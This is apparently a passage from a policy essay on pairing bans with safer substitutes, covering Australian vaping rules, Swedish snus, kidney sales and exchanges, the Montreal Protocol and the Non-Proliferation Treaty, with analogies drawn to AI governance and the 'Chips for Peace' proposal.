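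Surveys show that smoking and young adult vaping have fallen in Australia despite its black market. *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* reports results from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's 2025 survey of more than 17,500 people. Daily smoking among people aged 14 and over fell from 8.3% in 2022–23 to 5.6%, and vaping among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 20.6% to 14%. The share of that age group who had never smoked rose from 83.4% to 90.0%, according to *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026), from the anti-smoking organisation Quit.

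The University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) argues from survey data that the pharmacy rule is working, since youth vaping fell and young people did not turn to cigarettes. This seems to conflict with the American studies. But the rule applied across the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected state to compare with. Vapes also remained easy to buy illegally, and smokers could still switch to them. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if vapes disappeared. It also changed provider in 2025, which may have affected the results.

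The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), however, estimates from nicotine residues in wastewater that Australians consumed almost 40% more nicotine in 2025 than in 2017, or 22% more per person (*Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products*, 2026). The illegal share rose from 12% to 80%. Wastewater cannot show whether more people use nicotine or the same people use more of it. Simon Chapman (2026), a public health researcher who supports the Australian rules, thinks heavier use is likely. He points to disposable vapes that deliver far more nicotine than older ones, and to illegal nicotine pouches, which 8.4% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used in the past year. If he is right, nicotine use could rise while harm falls. But the ABS attributes much of the increase to illegal cigarettes, which would be worse for health, although it uses a statistical model to estimate the split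 between products.

Chapman also compares Australia with New Zealand. Current smoking is similar, at 7.8% in Australia and 8.3% in New Zealand, but 13.8% of New Zealanders vape, compared with 6.0% of Australians. Daily smoking in New Zealand still fell under open sale, from about 12% to 7% in the four years to 2023–24. But open sale has also come with much more vaping, some of it by people who would never have smoked. The surveys differ in method, and we don't know what would have happened in either country under the other's rules.

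Neither side in Australia has given way. Labor and Greens senators opposed wider sales, and in October 2026 an opposition MP accused the government of fuelling organised crime (O'Donoghue, 2026, *'Let's be serious'*). The medicines regulator seized more than 24 million illegal products in the year to June 2026, with nicotine and vaping products at the top of the list (O'Donoghue, 2026, *More than 24 million illegal products seized in 2025/26*). Nobody can tell from the seizure figure whether supply is shrinking without knowing how many products got through.

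### Snus in Sweden

Sweden has a much longer record with a safer product called snus, a moist tobacco that people hold under the lip to get nicotine without smoke. Swedish makers heat-treat the tobacco instead of fermenting it, which lowers the levels of some chemicals that cause cancer. The European Union banned sales of snus in 1992, but Sweden won an exemption when it joined in 1995.

In 1980 about 36% of Swedish men and 29% of Swedish women smoked daily. Over the next two decades snus became popular among men but not among women, and by 2000 fewer men than women smoked. Today about 5% of Swedish adults smoke daily, and Swedish men's death rates from lung cancer are among the lowest in the EU.

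Swedish women also gave up smoking in large numbers, mostly without snus, so taxes, smoking bans and changing attitudes must explain part of the decline. But there is little evidence that snus led men to smoke. In a survey that Lars Ramström and Jonathan Foulds published in 2006, 20% of men who had started with snus went on to smoke daily, compared with 47% of other men. Some snus users may have avoided cigarettes because they disliked smoke. If a shared taste for nicotine were the only link between snus and smoking, though, snus users should have been more likely to smoke than other men.

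Sweden reduced smoking without ending nicotine use, and about a fifth of men still use snus daily. Snus carries some risks, including to pregnancies, but the modelling estimate cited earlier suggests that it reduces harm as long as at least 7% of its use replaces smoking. Nicotine pouches, which look like snus but contain no tobacco, have since become popular with young Swedish women, few of whom would otherwise have smoked. The share of use that replaces smoking may be far lower among these women than among the men who switched to snus in the 1980s.

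### Companies that sell both products

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, bought Sweden's main snus maker and its Zyn nicotine pouches in 2022. British American Tobacco sells cigarettes, vapes and pouches. Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the vape maker Juul in 2018.

Suppose a company earns $10 a month from a smoker and $6 from a vaper. A firm that sells only vapes gains $6 from a smoker who switches and $6 from a teenager who starts. A firm that also sells cigarettes loses $4 when its own customer switches, but still gains $6 from the teenager. It can also gain from a smoker who vapes at work and keeps smoking at home. Its most profitable vape sales may therefore be the ones that reduce harm the least. An AI company that sells restricted and riskier systems side by side could face the same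 conflict between profit and reducing harm.

Competition can give a cigarette company a reason to sell vapes. If a smoker would otherwise have switched to a rival's vape, the company loses $10 by doing nothing and only $4 by supplying its own. Taxes can help too, if they make vapes more profitable than cigarettes. Philip Morris International now gets around 40% of its revenue from smoke-free products, which suggests that a cigarette company can shift much of its business to a substitute when it has reason to. It still shipped more than 600 billion cigarettes in 2024.

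Cigarette makers can also profit when governments restrict safer substitutes. Davis and colleagues mention protecting cigarette makers from competition as a possible motive for flavour rules, alongside tax revenue, but they give no evidence that this protection was the motive for Canada's rules. If their estimate is right, those rules raised cigarette sales by nearly a tenth.

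## Banning kidney sales, paying donors and arranging exchanges

Vapes and methadone are safer versions of products that harm their users. A transplanted kidney, by contrast, usually saves or lengthens the recipient's life, and nobody wants to reduce patients' demand for kidneys. Governments object to buying kidneys from living people, so a substitute in this case is another source of kidneys.

When both kidneys fail, a patient needs either a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, usually for several hours three times a week. Most people can live with one kidney, so a healthy person can donate the other. The other kidneys used for transplants come from people who have just died. About 815,000 Americans have kidney failure and more than 555,000 are on dialysis, according to United Therapeutics, a US company that breeds pigs for their organs. About 90,000 are on the waiting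 list for a transplant. US hospitals transplanted about 28,000 kidneys in 2024, about 22,000 of them from deceased donors. According to eGenesis, a rival company, 60% of dialysis patients die within five years. Kidney failure costs US taxpayers $52 billion a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026).

The waiting list understates the need. United Therapeutics cites a 2021 study in which only 12% of patients had joined the list three years after starting dialysis, and more than 40% had died. Some were too ill for surgery, but joining also requires a doctor's referral. A country's list can therefore be short because it has plenty of kidneys or because few patients get onto it.

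### Why almost every country bans sales

The US Congress banned the sale of organs in 1984, after a Virginia doctor proposed a business to broker kidneys, including some from poor people abroad. Donors may recover expenses such as travel, but nobody may give them anything else of value for the organ. European countries have similar rules, and Iran is the only country with a legal national system for paying donors.

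The economist Alvin Roth attributes such bans to what he calls repugnance, people's aversion to a transaction they have no part in. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he gives the example of a 1998 referendum in which Californians outlawed selling horsemeat for people to eat. The law had nothing to do with food safety or cruelty, and killing horses for pet food apparently stayed legal. Repugnance can fade, as it did for life insurance and for charging interest on loans. People often accept a transaction until it involves money. For example, someone who gives a kidney to a stranger is admired, but selling it to the same stranger is a crime.

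Some objections to payment are moral. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but said trading in organs treats the body as an object. Economists reply that poorer people already take dangerous jobs for money, and few of us think this makes them less human. Other critics fear that money would coerce the poor. When a group of doctors and academics proposed giving each donor insurance, expenses and $5,000, one opponent answered that this could be several months' pay for someone on the minimum wage. Roth knows of no part of contract law that treats a high price as coercion. Critics also worry that sales might lead to other practices, such as lenders accepting a kidney as collateral.

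Payment could even reduce the supply, if people who would have given a kidney for nothing no longer want to. If it deterred a tenth of the living donors and bereaved families who now provide 28,000 kidneys a year, the first 2,800 paid kidneys would only make up the loss. Researchers can study whether this happens, but Roth doubts that such evidence will end the argument. He compares repugnance to a technical barrier that market designers have to work around, however large the potential gains.

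### The case for a price

Becker and Elias (2007), in *Introducing Incentives in the Market for Live and Cadaveric Organ Donations*, estimated what it would take to bring in enough donors. They assumed that donating carries a 0.1% risk of death and valued a life at $5 million, a figure based on how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs. They then added $2,700 for lost earnings and $7,500 for a possible loss in quality of life:

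0.001 × $5,000,000 + $2,700 + $7,500 = $15,200

Becker and Elias estimated that a payment of about $15,000 would increase kidney transplants by 44%, to about 20,000 a year (AMNews, 2008). They also calculated that payment could eliminate the long queues for organs while adding no more than about 12% to the cost of transplant surgery. In the University at Buffalo's *Paying for Donor Organs Could Drastically Increase Availability* (2007), Elias argued that there are far more potential living donors than transplants needed, and that the ban blocks almost all of these donors.

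Donating has since become safer. A 2024 study in JAMA led by Allan Massie found about 0.9 deaths per 10,000 US donors over the previous decade, which would cut the first term of the sum from $5,000 to about $450. But US hospitals now transplant far more than 20,000 kidneys a year without paying donors, and the queue remains. Clearing it would take many more donors than that total suggests.

The $15,000 figure is based on an average American, but the first people to accept it would probably be those who need the money most. The case for payment therefore depends heavily on what happens to them afterwards.

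### What happened to sellers in India

*Economic and health consequences of selling a kidney in India* (Goyal et al., 2002) reports on interviews with 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Of these sellers, 96% sold to pay off debts. Brokers and clinics promised them an average of $1,410 but paid $1,070, according to *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Succeed*, a summary of the study.

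| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average family income at the time of the sale | $660 a year |
| Average family income when interviewed | $420 a year |
| Sold to clear debts and still in debt | 216 of 292 |
| Said their health had got worse | about 86% |
| Would not recommend selling | 79% |

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall in income the operation caused. Equally indebted families who kept their kidneys may also have become poorer. Sellers had to recall their income from years before, and Goyal told VOA that relatives were often in the room, which may have kept women from saying that someone had forced them to sell. Even so, most sellers wanted to get out of debt, and most were still in debt.

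Supporters of legal payment can answer that these sales were badly run. India banned the trade in 1994, around the time of the average sale in the study, and someone who sells a kidney illegally can hardly sue a broker for the missing $340. Reason's *Healthcare* (1990) described a more orderly scheme that an Indian surgeon named Reddy ran before the ban. His clinic excluded middlemen and paid a flat 27,500 rupees, more than seven years' average wages, plus three years of health insurance. One seller bought a small farm. But a few success stories are much weaker evidence than 305 interviews, and a fair price alone would not protect a labourer who can no longer do heavy work.

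The pattern is similar elsewhere in South Asia. A review covered by Medical Xpress (2024) found that poverty was the main reason people there sold kidneys, and that brokers play a large part in the trade in several countries. Moazam et al. describe social and psychological harm among sellers in Pakistan. These studies are good evidence against an unregulated trade, but they can't show whether a government could run a better one.

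### Iran's regulated payments

Iran has had a system for paying kidney donors since 1988. Ahad Ghods and Shekoufeh Savaj, two Iranian doctors, described it in a 2006 article. A charity run by kidney patients matches donors with recipients and takes no commission. The government pays for the operation and gives the donor a fixed award, then about $1,200, and a year of health insurance. The patient and donor also agree on a further payment through the charity, and other charities help patients who cannot afford it. Foreigners may not receive kidneys from Iranian donors.

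Ghods and Savaj reported that Iran had eliminated its kidney waiting list by 1999. By the end of 2005, unrelated living donors, most of them paid, had supplied 15,365 of the 19,609 kidneys transplanted in Iran. About half of the recipients in one sample were poor, so kidneys did not go only to the rich, but 84% of the paid donors were poor too. Roth mentions their claim that the availability of paid donors had reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate.

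There are good reasons to doubt that Iran met its need for kidneys. In 2016 the Associated Press reported about 2,700 kidney transplants a year there, or roughly 34 per million people. The United States then performed about 56 per million and had around 100,000 patients waiting. Americans have more kidney failure, which explains part of the gap, but Iran's short waiting list probably also reflected how few patients doctors had diagnosed and referred. The Associated Press reported that about 25,000 Iranians were on dialysis and that most did not seek a transplant, because of age or other illness. More recently, the Iranian Society of Organ Donation has said about 25,000 people are waiting for organs of all kinds. Patients who can't pay a donor may have to wait for a kidney from someone who has died.

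Regulation also left many sellers dissatisfied. The urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 of them in the city of Kermanshah and reported in 2001 that 85% would not sell again. Private deals continued too. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times found sellers advertising on walls near a Tehran hospital, hoping to get more than the official price. Legal payment very likely gave many Iranians a transplant sooner, but the claim that it ended the shortage relies on a waiting list that omitted many people who needed a kidney.

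### Exchanging kidneys without money

Many patients have a relative who is willing to give them a kidney but can't, because their blood types or immune systems are incompatible. Suppose Maria, who has type A blood, needs a kidney, and her husband Tom, who has type B, wants to donate one. In another city, David has type B and needs a kidney, and his sister Ruth has type A and wants to donate. Neither donor can give to their own relative, but Tom can give to David and Ruth can give to Maria.

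An exchange programme enters both pairs in a database with their blood types and other medical details. Software searches for matches and finds that Tom could give to David and Ruth to Maria. A laboratory then mixes blood from each donor with blood from the new recipient, to check that the recipient's antibodies will not attack the kidney. If both tests succeed, surgeons usually begin removing the two kidneys at the same time. Otherwise Ruth could change her mind after David had received Tom's kidney, and no court would make her go ahead. Maria would then have neither a transplant nor a donor to offer anyone else.

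A donor who wants to help a stranger can start a *chain*. That donor gives to Maria, Maria's partner Tom then gives to David, and David's partner Ruth gives to a third patient, whose own donor can continue the chain. Each patient receives a kidney before their partner gives one, so the operations can take place weeks apart. If Ruth backs out, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The surgeon Michael Rees and colleagues reported in 2009 on a chain that had produced ten transplants in eight months.

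Roth helped to design the first exchange programme in New England. He observed that people did not object to exchange as they did to payment, although Tom in effect buys Maria a kidney with one of his own. Congress amended the 1984 law in 2007 to make clear that exchange was legal and did not count as payment. Exchange met part of the demand for kidneys without cash, and the ban on sales remained.

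Kidney exchanges have increased transplants, but only modestly. Roth thought in 2007 that a national system might add several thousand transplants a year. US hospitals now perform more than 1,000 a year through exchanges and chains. That is at least a sixth of transplants from living donors, but only about 4% of all kidney transplants and little more than 1% of the number of people waiting. Exchanges do not directly help patients who have no willing donor, and they work badly for patients with type O blood, who can normally accept only a type O kidney. Type O donors can give to almost anyone, so most donate directly instead of joining an exchange.

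Without kidney exchange, most of the patients in these programmes would probably have stayed on dialysis rather than bought a kidney abroad. Exchange therefore adds transplants, but we can learn little from its success in the United States about whether a legal source of kidneys draws buyers away from an illegal one.

### Israel closes one route and opens another

A larger legal supply has displaced an illegal trade before. In the 1820s British anatomists could legally dissect only the bodies of executed murderers, so they bought corpses from grave robbers. The Anatomy Act of 1832 gave them a much larger legal supply, and the grave robbers soon lost their trade. The new supply was mostly unclaimed bodies from workhouses and hospitals, so the people dissected were mostly poor.

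Israel provides the closest modern test. Its health insurers used to pay for transplants abroad without asking where the organ came from. In 2005 a patient told the heart surgeon Jacob Lavee that he had a date set for a heart transplant in China, which implied that the donor's death was scheduled. Lavee helped draft the Organ Transplantation Law of 2008, which banned organ trading and stopped insurers from paying for transplants abroad that involved it. The law also gave priority on the waiting list to registered donors and to close relatives of people whose organs had gone to others.

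Lavee and colleagues reported in 2013 that the number of Israelis who had kidney transplants abroad fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011. In Israel, transplants from living donors rose from about 70 in 2010 to 117 in 2011, and deceased donors rose from 7.8 to 11.4 per million people. In a country of nearly eight million, that is about 28 more deceased donors, each with up to two usable kidneys. The two increases add up to roughly 100 kidneys at most, compared with 120 fewer transplants abroad. These comparisons start in different years, and a single year can mislead, but the new supply in Israel may have replaced much of what patients had been getting abroad.

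It is much harder to say which change did what, because several came close together.

| Change | When | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| China and the Philippines restricted transplants for foreigners | 2007–08 | Less travel |
| Insurers stopped paying for illegal transplants | 2008 law | Less travel, more demand for donors at home |
| A separate law set clearer rules for brain death | 2008 law | More deceased donors |
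| The state began to compensate living donors for lost earnings and other costs | 2008 law, phased in | More living donors |
| A religious charity, Matnat Chaim, began recruiting people to give a kidney to strangers | 2009 | More living donors |
| Campaigns publicised the priority rule | From late 2010 | More registrations and family consent |

The insurance rule is the most likely cause of much of the fall in travel, since few families could pay for a transplant abroad without insurance. It was also easy to enforce, because the state only had to monitor a few insurers, not thousands of patients. But patients who can no longer go abroad may ask a relative for a kidney, so the insurance rule could also have raised donation at home, even if the priority rule had no effect.

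The best evidence on the priority rule comes from a 2016 study by Avraham Stoler and colleagues, including Roth and Lavee. They examined every request that Israeli hospitals made to families of potential deceased donors from 1998 to 2015. Families agreed 45.0% of the time before the campaigns and 55.1% afterwards. Most of the increase came from families whose relative had never registered. These families may have agreed partly because donating gave them priority too, but the publicity could also have persuaded them. The new rules applied throughout Israel, so there was no region to compare against. Israel's experience therefore supports combining a ban with a new source of supply, but it can't show that either would have worked alone.

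### Rewards for donors and kidneys from pigs

Current US proposals try to increase donation without creating a market. In December 2026 the Senate passed the Living Donor Protection Act by unanimous consent, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), which represents people with polycystic kidney disease. The bill removes barriers donors face with insurance and medical leave. It does not pay them, which may be why no senator objected.

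The End Kidney Deaths Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, would go further by giving people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. In *Let's end kidney deaths*, a blog post in favour of paying donors, Hunner (2025) points out that one such donor usually starts a chain that saves three or more lives. The design addresses some of the older objections. Patients would not pay, so the rich could not outbid the poor. The money would arrive slowly, so it would do little for people with urgent debts, which nearly all the sellers in Chennai had. But $50,000 would still tempt a cleaner far more than a lawyer, and critics who think payment degrades donation will object just as much to a tax credit.

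Using pig kidneys would avoid the question of paying people for theirs. In 2007 Roth would not guess whether bans on kidney sales would be repealed before a medical breakthrough of this kind. The bans are still in place, and pig kidneys have reached clinical trials. Companies edit the pigs' genes so that human immune systems are less likely to reject the organs. United Therapeutics announced the first transplant in its trial, EXPAND, in November 2025. It planned to review the first six patients before expanding the trial, and its *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney* lists a target of 50. eGenesis expects to begin a 33-patient trial in early 2027.

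The results so far come from very few people. Five patients have received eGenesis kidneys outside a formal trial since March 2024, and three of them went more than eight months without dialysis. The first recipient died after 52 days from heart problems, which his doctors considered unrelated to the transplant. Another, Tim Andrews, lived with a pig kidney for 271 days, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. Because of an infection, his doctors had reduced the drugs that suppress his immune system, and the kidney later became inflamed and failed. He received a human kidney in January 2026.

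For now, a pig kidney may keep a patient off dialysis for some months during the wait for a human one, but it doesn't shorten the queue. To replace human donors, pig kidneys would have to last for years, and companies would have to produce them by the tens of thousands. United Therapeutics opened a plant in Houston in October 2026 to make pig organs commercially (Adkison, 2026, *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs*), but it still needs federal approval to sell them.

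## Treaties that paired a ban with an alternative

Israel could act alone to stop its insurers from paying for illegal transplants, but one country's ban does little about ozone loss or nuclear weapons if others carry on. Two treaties on these problems were meant to bind nearly every government, and both came with an alternative. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy ozone while companies developed replacements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

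### The chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators

Researchers at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, propel hairspray, blow foam insulation and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the US company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, according to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study of the company's strategy.

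In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also said that industries linked to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

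Spray cans were the first products to move away from CFCs, because other propellants were already available and cheaper. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and its competitors followed. Almost every American company had switched before federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. (One of them worked for the treaty's secretariat.) Most of Europe kept using CFCs in aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost about 20% of the global market by acting alone. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the fall in aerosols.

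### Whether the ban or the substitutes came first

Refrigerators had no cheap alternative to CFCs. DuPont's scientists had found several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The table shows the company's later work alongside the threat of regulation. It draws on Maxwell and Briscoe's account, two reports from the time (the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* and the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*), and a later report in the trade paper ACHR News.

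| Period | Threat of regulation | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Forecasts of ozone loss fall to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration shows little interest in new rules | Stops funding research on replacements |
| 1985–86 | British scientists report a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and US officials call for an 85% cut in production | Comes out in favour of international limits |
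| 1987–88 | 24 countries and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol | Promises most of its CFC profits to research, and calls for a total phase-out while key replacements are still at least five years away |
| 1989–91 | The treaty takes effect and governments tighten it | Files 20 patents on a new family of coolants and starts selling them |

DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. The loss of the aerosol market had left US producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so DuPont expected fewer competitors and higher margins. But it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and nobody would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, who became DuPont's chairman, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they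 were more expensive".

The higher price of CFC substitutes was easy to bear once everyone had to pay it. CFCs cost $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, according to Andersen and colleagues. If a refrigerator held 200 grams of coolant, a substitute at five to ten times the price would add about $1 to $3 to its cost. Manufacturers worried more about the expense of redesigning the refrigerator, which this estimate leaves out.

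The substitutes were therefore much more a result of the expected ban than a cause of it. DuPont dropped its research when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned, although a study of one company cannot show what it would have done without regulation. Still, governments had some reason to think substitutes were possible. DuPont already knew of promising chemicals when it changed its position, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the case for a phase-out became much stronger once industry conceded that it could develop replacements within five years.

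Bengio hopes that AI companies will adopt a safe method once one exists and can compete. The history of spray cans supports this hope, since spray-can makers switched to cheaper propellants before the law required it. The history of refrigeration suggests that if the safe method costs more, companies may not adopt it until a rule bans the cheaper option.

### How the treaty worked

The first version of the Protocol required countries to halve CFC production by about 2000. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not easily escape the rules by moving abroad. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs. Governments have since strengthened the treaty many times, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

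By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the controlled chemicals, according to Andersen and colleagues. They expected the chlorine and bromine that attack ozone to return to pre-1980 levels around mid-century, and the ozone layer to recover by the end of the century.

New chemicals like DuPont's replaced the old ones in only about 15% of uses. For the other 85%, people used a different technology, stopped the old chemicals from escaping, or did without. Some electronics companies, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with water. DuPont's products may have mattered most for winning the industry's support, after which thousands of other companies found their own solutions.

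Some manufacturers violated the ban. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries had supposedly stopped making by 2010, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using it illegally. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Inspectors had missed the factories, but CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so instruments thousands of miles away could detect them. Scientists couldn't detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves no comparable trace in the air.

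### A replacement that warmed the climate

The coolants DuPont patented were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. They contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone, but they trap heat. HFC-134a, which replaced a common CFC in refrigerators and cars, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century.

The CFC that HFC-134a replaced was worse, warming the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. On climate alone, the relative harm of HFC-134a was about 0.14, and every kilogram that replaced that CFC reduced warming. But once the ban took CFCs off the market, HFCs had to be compared with other coolants, some of which, such as isobutane, hardly warm the climate. Demand for air conditioning was also growing fast. A 2009 paper led by Guus Velders projected that by 2050 HFC emissions could cause 9–19% as much warming as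 the carbon dioxide emissions expected by then.

Governments listed HFCs as greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but did not agree to phase them down worldwide until the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. By then, companies had spent 25 years building factories and appliances around HFCs. The amendment requires rich countries to cut their use by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045.

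A regulator who judged HFCs only by their effect on ozone would have put their harm, s, close to zero. Regulators could make the same mistake with a safer AI product if they tested only for the danger that prompted the ban. A system that never helps with cyberattacks might still leave a hospital unable to work without it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could correct their mistake because expert panels kept reviewing the evidence and the treaty had a procedure for adding new chemicals.

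### Civilian technology in exchange for giving up the bomb

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much of the same equipment. Most reactors run on enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7% to between 3% and 5%. The same kind of enrichment plant can raise it to about 90%, the level weapons usually need. Reactors also create plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it for use in a bomb.

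In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote those uses and check that nobody used the technology for military purposes. Under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had already tested a weapon promised not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament.

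Under the treaty, each state without nuclear weapons reports its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone could build the bomb. These checks work only for material the inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

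India showed what could happen without such inspections. Canada had supplied a research reactor called Cirus, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both after India promised to use them peacefully. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA did not inspect Cirus. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in May 1974 exploded a device, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

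Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export rules. From 1978, US law allowed major nuclear exports only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the group adopted a similar rule in 1992.

Civilian nuclear technology was an incentive for countries to give up weapons. Electricity does not meet a government's demand for a bomb the way a new coolant meets the demand for a cold refrigerator. Protection by a nuclear-armed ally was a closer substitute, because it offered countries such as Japan some of the security they might have sought from weapons of their own.

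### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Two political scientists reached apparently opposite conclusions about this exchange. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found no clear link between nuclear energy programmes and weapons.

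| | Fuhrmann | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as civilian nuclear activity | Agreements to share technology, materials or knowledge, including training and research reactors | A power reactor in operation or under construction |
| Data | More than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, 1950–2000 | Each country in each year, 1954–2000 |
| Other evidence | Histories of India and Pakistan | US intelligence assessments, sanctions and histories of several countries |
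| Advice to suppliers | Reconsider helping other countries | Keep exporting, with controls |

In Miller's data, countries that had a power reactor or were building one started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for the rest. This gap is weak support for Fuhrmann, because rich industrial countries find it easier to build both reactors and bombs. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40% higher with an energy programme, but chance could easily explain the difference. In most of Miller's other models, the odds were slightly lower with an energy programme.

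These rates come from only about 15 decisions to seek a bomb, roughly four of them by countries with an energy programme. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect, but a very large one is unlikely, since 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Among countries that sought weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

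The two studies differ mainly in what they count. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann also counts the Cirus research reactor as civilian help, while Miller leaves out research reactors. Training and a small reactor can give a country useful knowledge and even plutonium without making its electricity supply depend on foreign fuel.

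That dependence is part of Miller's explanation. Energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also make a secret weapons programme easier to spot and sanctions more painful. US intelligence agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of their assessments of countries with power reactors built or under way, and in 52% of their assessments of other countries. These figures cover only declassified assessments, which may not be typical. The agencies also overestimated weapons programmes much more often in the first group, so they may have been more suspicious of those countries. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking weapons, compared with 9% for countries without one.

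In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss US pressure over their nuclear weapons programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept the US demands, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan also relied on the United States for its defence, so fuel was only part of the reason it gave way. But France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States imposed no sanctions on France, and waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important.

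Both studies could therefore be right. Sharing knowledge may make nuclear weapons more likely, while supplying a service that a country needs every day may make them less likely, if the supplier is willing to stop providing it. Neither study shows how many countries would have built weapons if nobody had offered the exchange. Of the nine countries that have them today, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

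### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other members, and stopping non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk ones. O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its democratic allies should form the core, because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and AI systems.

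Poorer countries could choose benefits such as cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. These benefits would compensate them for the cost of regulation. Unlike nuclear electricity, they could also meet much of the demand that might otherwise lead a country to build its own system. A health ministry that can use a good model cheaply has less reason to train its own.

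The strongest objection to applying these treaties to AI is that its civilian and dangerous uses may run on the same model. Uranium fuel enriched to 4% cannot explode like a bomb, and turning it into bomb material takes more enrichment in equipment that inspectors can look for. CFCs were even easier to control, because a customs laboratory can tell a CFC from an HFC. But a criminal could use the same AI model that finds security flaws for a bank, without converting it first. CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), which recommends nuclear controls as a template, accepts that the same AI tools could serve both scientific discovery and weapons. Aguirre's plan to ban some AI systems and permit others would need a test that separates them as clearly as a laboratory separates CFCs from HFCs.

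Copying makes the problem worse, because a supplier can never be sure of getting a model back. Anyone can copy a model without limit and at no cost, which an article on the legal site Lawfare gives as a reason why sharing one with China would be effectively free. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received, much as India kept Cirus.

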